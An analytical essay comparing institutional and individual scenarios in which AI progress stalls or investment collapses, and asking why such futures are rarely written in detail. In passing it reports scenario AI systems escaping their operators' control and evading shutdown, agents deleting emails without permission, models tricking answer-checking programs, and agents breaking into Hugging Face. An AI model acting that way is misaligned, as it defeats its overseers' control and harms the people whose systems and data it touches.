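Few writers have written scenarios in which AI stalls, investment collapses or products remain unreliable. The fullest attempts come from three institutions. "AI Disappoints" is one of five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), developed in 2023. In June 2026 the office replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" and added a second scenario of slow progress, "Open Frontier". The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues includes two such scenarios, "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". "Plateau" is the slowest of the five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*.

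### How the writers chose their futures

In its 2026 report, the UK Government Office for Science started with five factors that it considered both important and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It described two extremes for each factor in 2030, giving 32 possible combinations. It then checked every pair of outcomes and dropped combinations containing an incompatible pair. Each incompatible pair rules out eight of the 32. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

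The vote selected "AI Disappoints" for variety, not likelihood. The office also left out largely benign futures and assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies, so that officials could test their own ideas. The problems in these scenarios are therefore partly a result of those choices. The office also rushed the first set to have it ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

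CFG used a similar method on a larger scale. It listed 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. Ruling out one pair of answers, such as an AI arms race without automated research, removes 128 of them. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which eventually became five scenarios with two endings each. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, though it did not consider those futures unlikely.

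Hobbs and colleagues focused on capability. They combined published research with interviews with nine experts and extrapolations of past trends. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched two scenarios, "Progress Slows" and the faster "Progress Continues", though some also found a stall plausible.

These exercises are not independent of one another, so agreement between the three institutions is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the OECD paper's writers advised CFG, as did two members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. The UK's AI Security Institute worked on the 2026 UK scenarios, and one of its staff was among the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed.

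### How capable the disappointing systems are

In "AI Disappoints", AI improves somewhat after the early 2020s but more slowly than many people expected, investors look for the next big development, and uptake is mixed. Both this scenario and "Slow Burn" score 1 for capability on a scale from 1 to 5, but the office sets the scale relative to the present, so in the 2026 edition even a 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". By 2030 these systems write nearly all code, outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and do well-defined jobs about as well as a competent human assistant. They still need a person to step in occasionally, and they are weak at open-ended tasks, original insights and remembering skills they learn on the job.

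The Government Office for Science lists its changes in an annex. It now thinks AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", because companies could still find new uses for existing models. It lowered the adoption score from 2 to 1, the lowest level it considers plausible for 2030, although a 1 still means widespread use. According to the annex, it raised the access score from 1 to 2 because open-weight models would remain fairly easy to obtain, but the score in the scenario itself is 3.

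"Open Frontier" grew out of "AI 'Wild West'", a world of moderately capable tools, fraud and identity theft. The office cut the scenario's capability score from 3 to 1, and its description of AI in 2030 is now almost identical to that of "Slow Burn". The two scenarios differ in nearly everything else. In "Slow Burn", AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early 20th century and mostly displaces junior staff. In "Open Frontier", it spreads about as fast as the internet did, and companies in the most exposed industries also lay off some middle managers.

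Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, no score changes by 2030. In "Progress Slows", language rises from 3 to 4, while social interaction, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning) rise from 2 to 3. Robotic intelligence stays at 2.

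The paper also has two variations on each scenario:

- **"AI as a Narrow Tool" (stall):** AI gets better at coding and mathematics but cannot string tasks together.
- **"Simple AI Agents" (stall):** AI monitors its own work better and can do simple computer tasks for users.
- **"Simple Robots" (slowdown):** Machines cope with changes in lighting, weather and clutter.
- **"Socially-Limited AI" (slowdown):** AI handles written conversation well but struggles when several people interact.

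"AI as a Narrow Tool" comes closest to the argument that reinforcement learning works only where a program can check the answers. It also shows that AI could stop improving at most work while still getting better at some.

Whole-number scores can hide years of progress, so the time horizons in the paper are more informative. For "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues doubled the longest software horizon then observed, 137 minutes, and reported the result as four hours. For "Progress Slows", they assumed that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes seven months, *n* doublings take this many months:

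7 × (1.3^*n* − 1) / 0.3

Five doublings then take 63 months instead of 35. The paper estimates a software horizon of two days in mid-2030. It counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so these are 24-hour days, and two of them equal 48 hours of work, a little more than an ordinary working week. Horizons for operating a computer to achieve a goal are much shorter, at three minutes in "Progress Stalls" and three hours in "Progress Slows".

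### Causes and market events

In the OECD scenarios, progress could stall because of technical limits, a steep fall in investment, public caution or government policy, and each cause leads to the same end state. A planner can use such a scenario whatever the cause turns out to be, but it includes no sequence of events to watch for.

In "Slow Burn", one of the UK scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because compute is scarce, current model designs reach their limits, and good data for specialised work is hard to find. An AI market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment in Britain. Many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies prove resilient and the country avoids a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered, and developers put more effort into products and industrial construction.

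In "Open Frontier", geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce, which pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight models. Frontier developers lose value as a result, which sets off a wider correction, also in 2028. The scenario's economic effects are unclear because the Government Office for Science describes the boost to growth as "modest" in its summary and "considerable" in a later table.

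The office gives no figure for either correction, but both sound milder than the slump in the Bank of England's July 2026 scenario. The office's outlook for the 2030s is less comfortable. After "Slow Burn", AI's lasting economic effect could be modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s. A new model design could also suddenly restart progress before institutions are prepared, and China could overtake the United States.

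"Plateau" is the only one of these scenarios with a detailed chronology. From mid-2025, models excel at coding and mathematics but still make basic mistakes about everyday physics. Developers start to run out of good data, and funding for huge data centres becomes harder to find. A trade war between the United States and China makes construction more expensive. By mid-2026, most AI chips are used for reinforcement learning. AI agents write many of the programs that check the models' answers, and the models often learn to trick these programs instead of mastering the task.

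In this scenario, capabilities have largely levelled off by late 2026, but small models that run on phones and laptops are thriving. CFG assumed that the largest training runs would initially grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in its fastest scenario. In early 2027 the leading company, called FrontierAI, bets on a final training run with five times more compute than any public model has used.

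In the ending called "A bright winter", that run brings only modest gains. A casual remark by FrontierAI's chief executive about a new AI winter makes headlines, AI shares plunge, and some start-ups fold. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 AI is cheap, familiar and widely used.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, so the plateau ends within about a year. Four months later, an American company releases a comparable open-weight model with protections against malicious retraining. A research group breaks the protections in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This ending is mainly about how quickly a capable model can spread, and has little to do with disappointing AI.

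### Security in the two UK scenarios

Investors' retreat constrains safety research in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but "Slow Burn" scores 4 for security and "Open Frontier" scores 2. The Government Office for Science attributes the difference largely to open-weight models, which are harder to monitor and whose safeguards users can easily remove. Capability is the same in both scenarios, so it cannot explain the difference.

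In "Slow Burn", agents sometimes delete emails without permission and hostile states use AI to influence voters, but defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software. In "Open Frontier", attackers generally have the advantage. AI systems in this scenario can run hacking campaigns for weeks, and a few escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown. The office chose these scores while building the scenarios, so the comparison illustrates its view of open models but does not test it.

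### Attempts by individual authors

Individual authors have written looser accounts. In *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. He expected steeply diminishing gains from larger models, and little benefit from reinforcement learning where answers are hard to check. He gave few dates, so the post is closer to a reasoned forecast than a scenario. He still expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of that.

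In another forum author's timeline, a trade war and an economic depression delay AI. Such a delay would be little evidence of the technology's limits, since development could speed up again once the economy recovered. Richard Jones's "Crash and burn" combines weak technology with a collapse in prices, but it is only a sketch.

The institutional scenarios compare as follows. Safety scores run from 1 (worst) to 5, and lengths are approximate.

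| Scenario | Cause of the slowdown | Dates | Market event | Safety outcome | Length and detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Disappoints" | Capability improves more slowly than expected | 2030 | Investors look elsewhere | 4 | Several pages, by theme |
| "Slow Burn" | Scarce compute and data, limits of model design | Slows after 2028, ends in 2030 | Correction in 2028, no UK recession | 4, defences generally keep pace | 1,100 words, by theme |
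| "Open Frontier" | Conflict disrupts supply of compute | Slows after 2028, ends in 2030 | Correction in 2028 as frontier developers lose value | 2, attackers have the advantage | 1,100 words, by theme |
| "Progress Stalls" | Technical limits, less investment, public caution or policy | Soon after 2025 to mid-2030 | None | Not described | 500 words plus scores, no events |
| "Progress Slows" | Milder versions of the same causes | After 2025 to mid-2030 | None | Not described | 600 words plus scores, no events |
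| "Plateau": "A bright winter" | Too little data, tricked checkers, scarce funding | Mid-2025 to early 2029 | AI shares plunge in 2027, recovery in 2028 | More cybercrime, but large organisations cope | 1,900 words, dated events |
| "Plateau": "Decentralised mayhem" | The same, until a training run succeeds in 2027 | Mid-2025 to mid-2029 | Shares of the top chip maker jump 20% | Widespread automated hacking | 2,300 words, dated events |

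### How the dates have held up

"Plateau" gives the most dates, so more of it can be checked against events. CFG was right that coding agents would become routine by mid-2026, by which time some developers refused to work without AI. But funding did not dry up as the scenario described, and the largest builders' capital spending reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. METR's November results showed that capabilities did not level off by late 2026 either. CFG also imagined a European company almost matching the leaders before the end of 2025, but the flagship models released in November 2026 came from three US companies.

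Shares did fall, but earlier than in any of the scenarios and for different reasons. In "A bright winter", investors sell because a huge training run has failed, whereas real investors in autumn 2026 were worried about debt, interest rates and politics while models kept improving. The corrections in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" are still two years away, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules them out.

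The OECD's time horizons went out of date fastest. Models had passed the horizon in "Progress Stalls" by the month the paper came out. By November, METR's estimate was about 40 hours, or a working week, close to the 48 hours that "Progress Slows" reaches in mid-2030. In "Progress Continues", the horizon by mid-2030 is 576 hours, or 24 round-the-clock days. If horizons kept doubling about every 3.6 months, AI would reach 576 hours about 14 months after November, in early 2028.

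These comparisons make AI look better than it is, because a program can check the answers to METR's tasks. In October 2026, agents still failed more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks in OpenAI's ordinary research. By that measure, the systems of late 2026 were still near the level of "Progress Stalls", though they were improving quickly. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, which remains possible.

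"Slow Burn", published in June 2026, depicts AI systems in 2030 that are weak at producing original insights. This may be too pessimistic. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November survives scrutiny, AI has already contributed to a major original insight, at least in mathematics. The proof would also count against Ruthenis's low expectations for language models, though less strongly, because a computer can check a proof. His doubts about work that is harder to check have held up better, since models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

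The best guess in the older UK set is in "AI 'Wild West'", where the Government Office for Science imagined cheap and capable AI products from authoritarian states going on sale around the world in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model that January, a year after the date on the report, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. The main security risk in the scenario is misuse of widely available tools, but in the best-known security incident of 2026, OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

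### What the scenarios leave out

None of the institutional scenarios describes an investment bust while AI keeps improving, partly because their methods make that combination unlikely to come up. CFG had a global economic crisis on its list of 25 factors but dropped it from the final nine because it considered the crisis a cause of other factors. The UK office has no separate factor for finance, even in its 2026 edition, which has six factors instead of five. In the OECD paper, falling investment is just one possible reason for slower progress.

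The slumps are also short. In "A bright winter", investors start to return the year after the crash, and in "Slow Burn" the market mostly recovers within two years. By the usual dates, the AI winters that began in the 1970s and 1980s lasted about six and thirteen years. A decade of scarce funding would test companies and governments much harder, since research teams would break up and nobody would replace ageing chips.

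The scenarios include little detail about the aftermath of a crash. Start-ups fold, but the scenarios do not describe who takes over their chips, trained models and customer data, or which lenders bear the losses. The UK scenarios briefly mention the cuts to safety research, without describing which work stops or who stops it.

"Decentralised mayhem" is the only one of these scenarios in which a developer holds back models. Its open-weight company keeps some of its software private because it fears misuse by others. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. A developer that repeatedly had to shelve models could miss its revenue targets even while its research advanced.

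The scenarios also leave out a future in which AI is highly capable but little used. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that barriers of access, law or culture could cause this, but its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI is more reliable and therefore more widely used. Rabanser and colleagues' findings on reliability make that assumption questionable. In all the scenarios above, unreliable products accompany weak or slowing capability, and none describes what employers and investors would do if AI kept getting more capable but they still had to check its work.

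## Why such futures are rarely written in detail

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Sun (*forecasts vs. fiction*, 2025) that it took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote it one period at a time and ran war games to work out how governments and companies might act. More than 100 people commented on a draft, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

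### Whether the gap is real

Five English-language web searches found several shorter texts, but no account on that scale of a plateau, an investment bust or products that stay unreliable. The searches did not cover books, newspapers, academic papers or other languages, so such an account may well exist.

The closest counterpart for a bust is *AI Bubble 2027*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron (2025). Zitron mocked *AI 2027* as fan fiction and then attempted "something similar", but without a strict timeline or a narrative. He listed events that he expected to end the boom, such as slower growth at Nvidia, a large cloud company ending its spending spree, and the collapse of OpenAI or Anthropic. He also quoted an investor's estimate that venture capital would run out within six quarters, or by about February 2027. He thought it would be nearly impossible for OpenAI or Anthropic to go public,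 but Anthropic did so in November 2026. Zitron also wrote a 2026 series on the subject, *What If...We're In An AI Bubble?*. *Thinking through an AI bubble*, from the newsletter AI and Academia, offers several short scenarios covering about five years.

The most detailed account of a plateau is still CFG's, which has about 1,100 words of narrative before its two endings. Other writers have combined a stall with another upheaval. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes, season by season, a future in which models stop getting much more intelligent. But its agents become so dependable that hiring for office work falls by over two-thirds by autumn 2026, which would be unlikely to disappoint investors. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) describes a future in which a depression and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan delay AI, and takes most of its technical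 assumptions from *AI 2027*.

Writers who expect a technical stall have mostly chosen forms other than the detailed scenario. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) expects language models to plateau and gives about twenty separate predictions. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who treats a plateau as one of two possible outcomes, gives it a paragraph.

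The claim that such futures are rarely written therefore holds only for long, closely dated scenarios, which are rare whatever they predict. The AI Futures Project offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives to its own scenario and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. If three works on the scale of *AI 2027* existed, and each team had been equally likely to write about fast or slow progress, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three chose fast progress. The effort such work takes might be enough to explain the shortage of detailed scenarios about slow progress.

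### Who writes and who pays

Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could write good scenarios, but most are busy building AI or trying to make it safe. He adds that nobody can criticise an unwritten prediction. Both reasons apply equally to boosters and sceptics, so neither explains why slow futures in particular are missing.

One explanation is that people who spend months writing AI scenarios mostly expect AI to change the world. Someone who expects it to disappoint has less reason to spend that long writing about it. Newcomers may also pick up the assumptions of those who train them. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises supervision on its *AI Futures Project* page for people who want to write scenarios that branch off *AI 2027*.

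The judges' preferences may be another reason. In a comment on Yitz's timeline, Kokotajlo called it the best alternative he had received so far but said it fell short of a prize, mainly because it "ends too soon". He wanted Yitz to continue until AGI arrived and describe how that would turn out for humanity. That was reasonable to ask of a story that stops in 2027, but a writer who expected no AGI for decades would have struggled to do it.

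The evidence for this explanation comes from only a few people, and some writers do not fit it. Lunt and Thane Ruthenis (in *A Bear Case*) both expect current methods to stall, yet they cared enough to write at length. But even they expect AI to become dangerous eventually.

A lack of funding for dissent does not seem to be the obstacle. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, held a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. That is nine times as many as the scenario contest attracted, although the prizes and publicity differed. But Open Philanthropy was paying for arguments, so a sceptic who wanted to win had good reason to write a critique rather than a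 scenario.

### Planning for the worst

Planners usually prepare for the most harmful futures, and a mild one may seem to need no plan. Lunt argues that a later date for dangerous AI "doesn't change what we should do about AI safety at all", just as it makes little difference whether a gunman intends to shoot you in five minutes or fifteen.

The institutions' own explanations are direct evidence that this reasoning shapes official scenarios. The UK government deliberately left out largely benign futures, and CFG discarded combinations it judged irrelevant or implausible. Two of CFG's rules apply only to futures in which AI does not greatly speed up AI research. One excludes an arms race between the United States and China. The other excludes futures without a method for controlling very advanced AI, on the grounds that the method would matter less there. Of CFG's 512 combinations, 256 are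 of this kind, and the two rules cut these to 64 while removing none of the others. CFG later merged the combinations into a few storylines, so the count is a crude measure, but slow futures clearly started with less variety.

This reasoning wrongly treats a bust as mild. A bust would hurt people, and governments would have to decide whether to rescue lenders while tax revenue was falling. The IMF's estimated loss of 1.1% of world output is large enough to justify a plan. Such futures may be rarely written in detail partly because central banks study the financial damage and AI institutes study powerful AI. If so, both could easily overlook a future in which a crash changes how companies develop powerful AI.

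### Stories and turning points

A plateau is difficult to narrate because it consists largely of things that don't happen. CFG avoided this problem by making its plot depend on a single training run. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues open with the last two astronauts leaving the Moon in December 1972, unaware that nobody would follow them. The scene works because readers already know this. Most of the drama in the rest of their scenario comes from unemployment and addictive social media.

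A bust has plenty of events for a story. In autumn 2026 alone, Nvidia's former chief executive returned, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering ever, and an election frightened investors in data centres. A lack of plot therefore cannot explain why there is no detailed account of a bust. It may discourage accounts of plateaus and unreliable products, but nobody seems to have tested this idea.

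### Attention and the Citrini report

Alarming texts about powerful AI can reach a very large audience. One example is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research wrote with Alap Shah and published on 22 February 2026. It is a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak.

In the memo, the economy crashes because AI succeeds. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend part of the savings on more AI. One company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. The dismissed workers buy less, which hurts other companies, and they replace more of their own staff to protect their profits. Citrini Research put office workers at half of US employment and about three-quarters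 of discretionary spending, so the damage spreads quickly. Loans to software companies go bad, and lenders start to doubt the mortgages of people who used to have safe, well-paid jobs.

On the Monday after the memo appeared, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market columnist at TheStreet Pro, named the memo as the main reason, while another column on the site also cited uncertainty over tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this was perhaps the first market dip that "a self-published work of fiction" had helped to cause. The memo had 24.4 million views on X, according to ForkLog. An essay that month by the AI executive Matt Shumer, who warned office workers about their jobs, had 85 million, according to Fortune (2026).

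These numbers are not evidence that readers prefer stories in which AI succeeds. Readers had no equally detailed account of disappointing AI to choose instead, and the claim that 95% of AI projects bring no return also spread widely. The memo is also about a financial crash, so readers may have responded more to the drama of the crash than to its cause, and an AI bust would be dramatic too.

The memo also shows how easily a scenario can seem to come true. Citrini Research dated the stock market's peak to October 2026, and US share prices did peak that month. But in the memo, the yield on ten-year US government bonds then fell from 4.3% to 3.2% over the following months as spending weakened. The actual yield was above 5% by early December.

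### Detail and probability

Adding detail to a scenario can never make it more likely. This is the conjunction rule, which for three events takes the form:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 40% chance of an investment bust by 2030. If one happens, she thinks there is a 30% chance that a failed refinancing triggers it. Given that trigger, she puts the chance that the bust starts in 2028 at 35%, and if it does, the chance that the government rescues the lender at 25%. The whole story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 1%, even though the chance of any bust is still 40%.

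People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, even though a suspension for any reason is at least as likely as one that follows an invasion. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

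Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. The evidence that vivid writing affects judgement is weaker. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found that vivid presentation alone usually made little difference. Far fewer people make the conjunction error, which is judging a detailed description more likely than a broader one that includes it, when a question asks how many cases out of 100 fit each description.

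A careful writer might avoid detail for these reasons. Ruthenis said he did not know the timings and would not predict which year the bubble would burst. The OECD paper gives several possible causes for a stall but describes no events. But the conjunction rule applies equally to fast progress, and Kokotajlo accepts that the chance of *AI 2027* coming true exactly as written is "extremely small". His remedy is to publish more branches, so that readers do not mistake any one for a certainty.

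The rule could explain the gap only if slow futures branched more than fast ones, which is plausible. Many of the later events in *AI 2027* follow from a single process, AI speeding up AI research, whereas a stall could come from a shortage of data, power or money, or from new laws. But nobody has measured whether slow futures branch more.

### Texts that go out of date

CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and kept revising them as AI advanced. If AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles every four months, it quadruples over eight months of writing. The OECD's stall scenario is the clearest example of how quickly scenarios can go out of date. By the month it was published, models had already passed its time horizon for 2030.

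Fast scenarios go out of date too. Kokotajlo recalls that an early draft of *AI 2027* had California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becoming law, which did not happen. His team avoided having to predict the 2024 presidential election only because they published after it. But a scenario in which progress stalls now is easier to refute, because a good new model can disprove it within weeks, while *AI 2027* placed its boldest claims two years ahead.

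Rapid progress is a well-supported reason why accounts of an immediate plateau are scarce, but it does little to explain why other disappointing futures are rarely written in detail. A writer can start the slowdown later, as the UK government did when it chose 2028, and an investment bust could happen even as models improve.

### How far the explanations go

Scenario writers themselves say that detailed scenarios take a lot of work and that planners focus on severe harm, so these two explanations have the best support. The beliefs of likely authors probably matter too, but there is little evidence for this. The effects of storytelling and public attention are mostly conjecture. A funder could test several of these explanations fairly cheaply by offering equal prizes for detailed scenarios of an AI boom and an AI bust, then comparing the entries.

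The lack of detailed scenarios about an investment bust is the hardest to explain. Such a scenario would have victims, dramatic events and a large audience of worried investors, and better models would not make it obsolete. The main reason may be the cost of producing one, together with whatever leads sceptics to prefer writing critiques.

### What is lost

Writing out a future step by step forces the author to consider consequences that a summary would skip. Kokotajlo says that an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI made him realise that companies falling behind a leader would gain a reason to demand safety regulation. In one of the *AI 2027* war games, players thought of using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which would let rival governments check whether the other side's leaders were keeping to a treaty. Nobody appears to have put similar effort into writing out a bust.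 Anyone who did would have to decide, for instance, who buys a bankrupt developer's models and which of its staff leave first.

Vague futures may also seem less likely than they are. In a 1994 experiment, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group to estimate the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. A reader who has read *AI 2027*'s month-by-month account, but has seen a stall mentioned only as one line in a list of possibilities, could underestimate the chance of a stall in the same way.

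A detailed scenario also gives critics specific steps to test and attack, as happened with Citrini Research's memo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises a reply to the memo by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He argued that mass automation would raise the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks, and that demand could collapse as the memo described only if the owners of AI spent none of their profits.

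There is also a good case that little is lost by leaving these futures without detail. The IMF and the Bank of England already estimate the damage from a fall in AI investment or AI shares, and the dot-com crash is a better guide to failing lenders and unemployed workers than an invented story. A plateau would leave governments more time to react than rapid progress would. Detailed scenarios can even do harm. Citrini Research said its memo was "a scenario, not a prediction", and investors still sold. A vivid account of a bust, published during the sell-off in November 2026, could have frightened lenders and made a real bust more likely.

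The second case is stronger for an ordinary plateau or crash, but much weaker for a bust during which models keep improving. The dot-com crash left bankrupt companies with unused cable and office furniture, so it is no guide to dealing with a bankrupt developer whose agents can break into other companies' computers.

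## Why sceptics write critiques and not scenarios

The best-known AI sceptics mostly explain what is wrong with other people's forecasts. Several also make predictions with specific dates, but these are short claims about single events rather than accounts of how a future would unfold.

### Who the sceptics are

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun doubt the current method of building advanced AI, but neither thinks that advanced AI is impossible. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into "a premise that I have long argued was unlikely to succeed". LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds AI models of the physical world.

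Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, doubts that change will come as fast as many people expect. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and that many people wrongly assume they move together.

Ed Zitron argues that AI companies will not earn back what they spend, which could be true even if their models kept improving.

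In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and that predictions of doom and of utopia both serve the companies selling those technologies. On this view, even a pessimistic scenario about "AI" accepts the marketing term by treating these technologies as one thing.

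The sceptics could agree on a critique of *AI 2027* but not on a scenario, because these doubts point to different futures. Marcus and LeCun's view suggests a plateau that ends when somebody finds a better method, Brooks's suggests slow and patchy adoption, and Zitron's suggests a bust.

### Where the burden of proof lies

One defence of writing only critiques is that whoever predicts an upheaval has to prove it. Brooks argues this way about humanoid robots. The chief executive of one robot company expects them in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks replies that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast, and he can make that objection without describing what homes will be like in 2030.

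Past rates of change are a sensible starting point, but evidence can outweigh them. Suppose a reader gives some upheaval a 5% chance, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the upheaval is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. AI has produced some evidence of this kind. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year. One year of revenue is a weaker test than eight years of launches, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the history of other technologies to AI software.

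The argument also assumes that the sceptic predicts continuity. Time horizons have doubled every few months, so a plateau would break a trend, and an investment bust would be an upheaval. A sceptic who predicts either has the same burden of proof as *AI 2027*.

### Rejecting one future without choosing another

Critics can logically reject a forecast without offering another. Someone who gives *AI 2027* a 2% chance can spread the other 98% over hundreds of futures and consider none of them likely.

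Brooks now tells himself to predict only in fields where he knows something. At the end of 2017 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200, but he dropped the idea because the current price made no sense to him, so "any future state may not either". A full scenario of an AI bust would need knowledge of bond markets, electricity regulation and politics as well as machine learning, and few critics know all of these. But *AI 2027* had the same problem and dealt with it by consulting specialists.

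The main objection to writing only critiques is that nobody can score a critic who states no expectation. *AI 2027* invited others to state their disagreements publicly so that people could "evaluate years later who was right". In its scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026 and the leading AI company earns $35 billion that year, and anyone can check both numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same team, has already scored the forecasts for 2025. A critic who says only that the scenario is implausible can claim to have been right if AI companies collapse, if they grow slowly, or if everything in the scenario happens five years late.

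Planners must also make assumptions about the remaining 98%. A finance ministry that dismisses *AI 2027* must still estimate next year's tax revenue, and that estimate includes an assumption about AI companies.

Sceptics might also avoid scenarios because they risk being publicly wrong, since a prediction with a date is easy to refute. That risk has not stopped Brooks, Marcus or Zitron, who have all published predictions with dates and got some of them wrong. It is unknown how many other sceptics it deters.

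### Speculation and present harms

Some sceptics also argue that detailed scenarios make speculation look like knowledge and distract from harm that is already happening. The first claim fits an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which added detail made a forecast seem more likely.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. A critic who warns that AI agents will replace every office worker by 2028, for example, is repeating the company's sales pitch. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also wrote a 2024 essay criticising researchers who publicly condemn the harms of technology but choose to study whatever new technology is getting the most hype, even though few people use it yet.

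Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so that complaint no longer applies to research on current AI products. It still applies to research on superintelligence. It also applies to critiques, because a long rebuttal of *AI 2027* keeps its readers' attention on *AI 2027*.

The argument is weaker against scenarios in which AI disappoints, because these do not repeat the companies' claims and can draw attention to present harm. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, US utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, partly to supply data centres, and are raising everyone's rates to pay for it. Regulators approved increases of about $29 billion in the first half of 2025, compared with $12 billion a year earlier. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects that if the data centres closed, some utilities would ask regulators to let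 them recover the cost from all customers. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users, some of which include exit fees for data centres that close early.

The Columbia Journalism Review has published an argument for "constructive" technology criticism, which proposes alternatives as well as finding fault. Those alternatives are better futures to aim for, whereas a sceptic's scenario would describe a likely one.

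### What "nothing dramatic" implies

A sceptic might also say that continuity needs no story. If 2030 will look much like 2026, there is little to narrate.

But describing even a quiet future means making claims about jobs. For 2025, Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce and probably less than 5%. The United States has about 170 million workers, so 5% would be 8.5 million people, more than were unemployed at the time. Marcus was right, but he would also have been right in a severe labour crisis. In April 2026 he wrote an article, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, called "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)", but gave no date for the "yet".

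The spending on AI is harder to reconcile with a quiet future. The four largest builders planned to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. If AI turns out to be a moderately useful office tool, that spending may never pay for itself, and somebody will have to take the losses. Anyone who thinks AI is badly overhyped but expects nothing dramatic to happen needs to explain who that will be. Even an unexciting answer, such as advertising profits covering the losses over ten years, is a forecast.

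If AI disappointed, courts would still have to finish the copyright cases against AI developers, and legislatures would have to decide whether to keep rules written for more powerful systems than the ones developers built.

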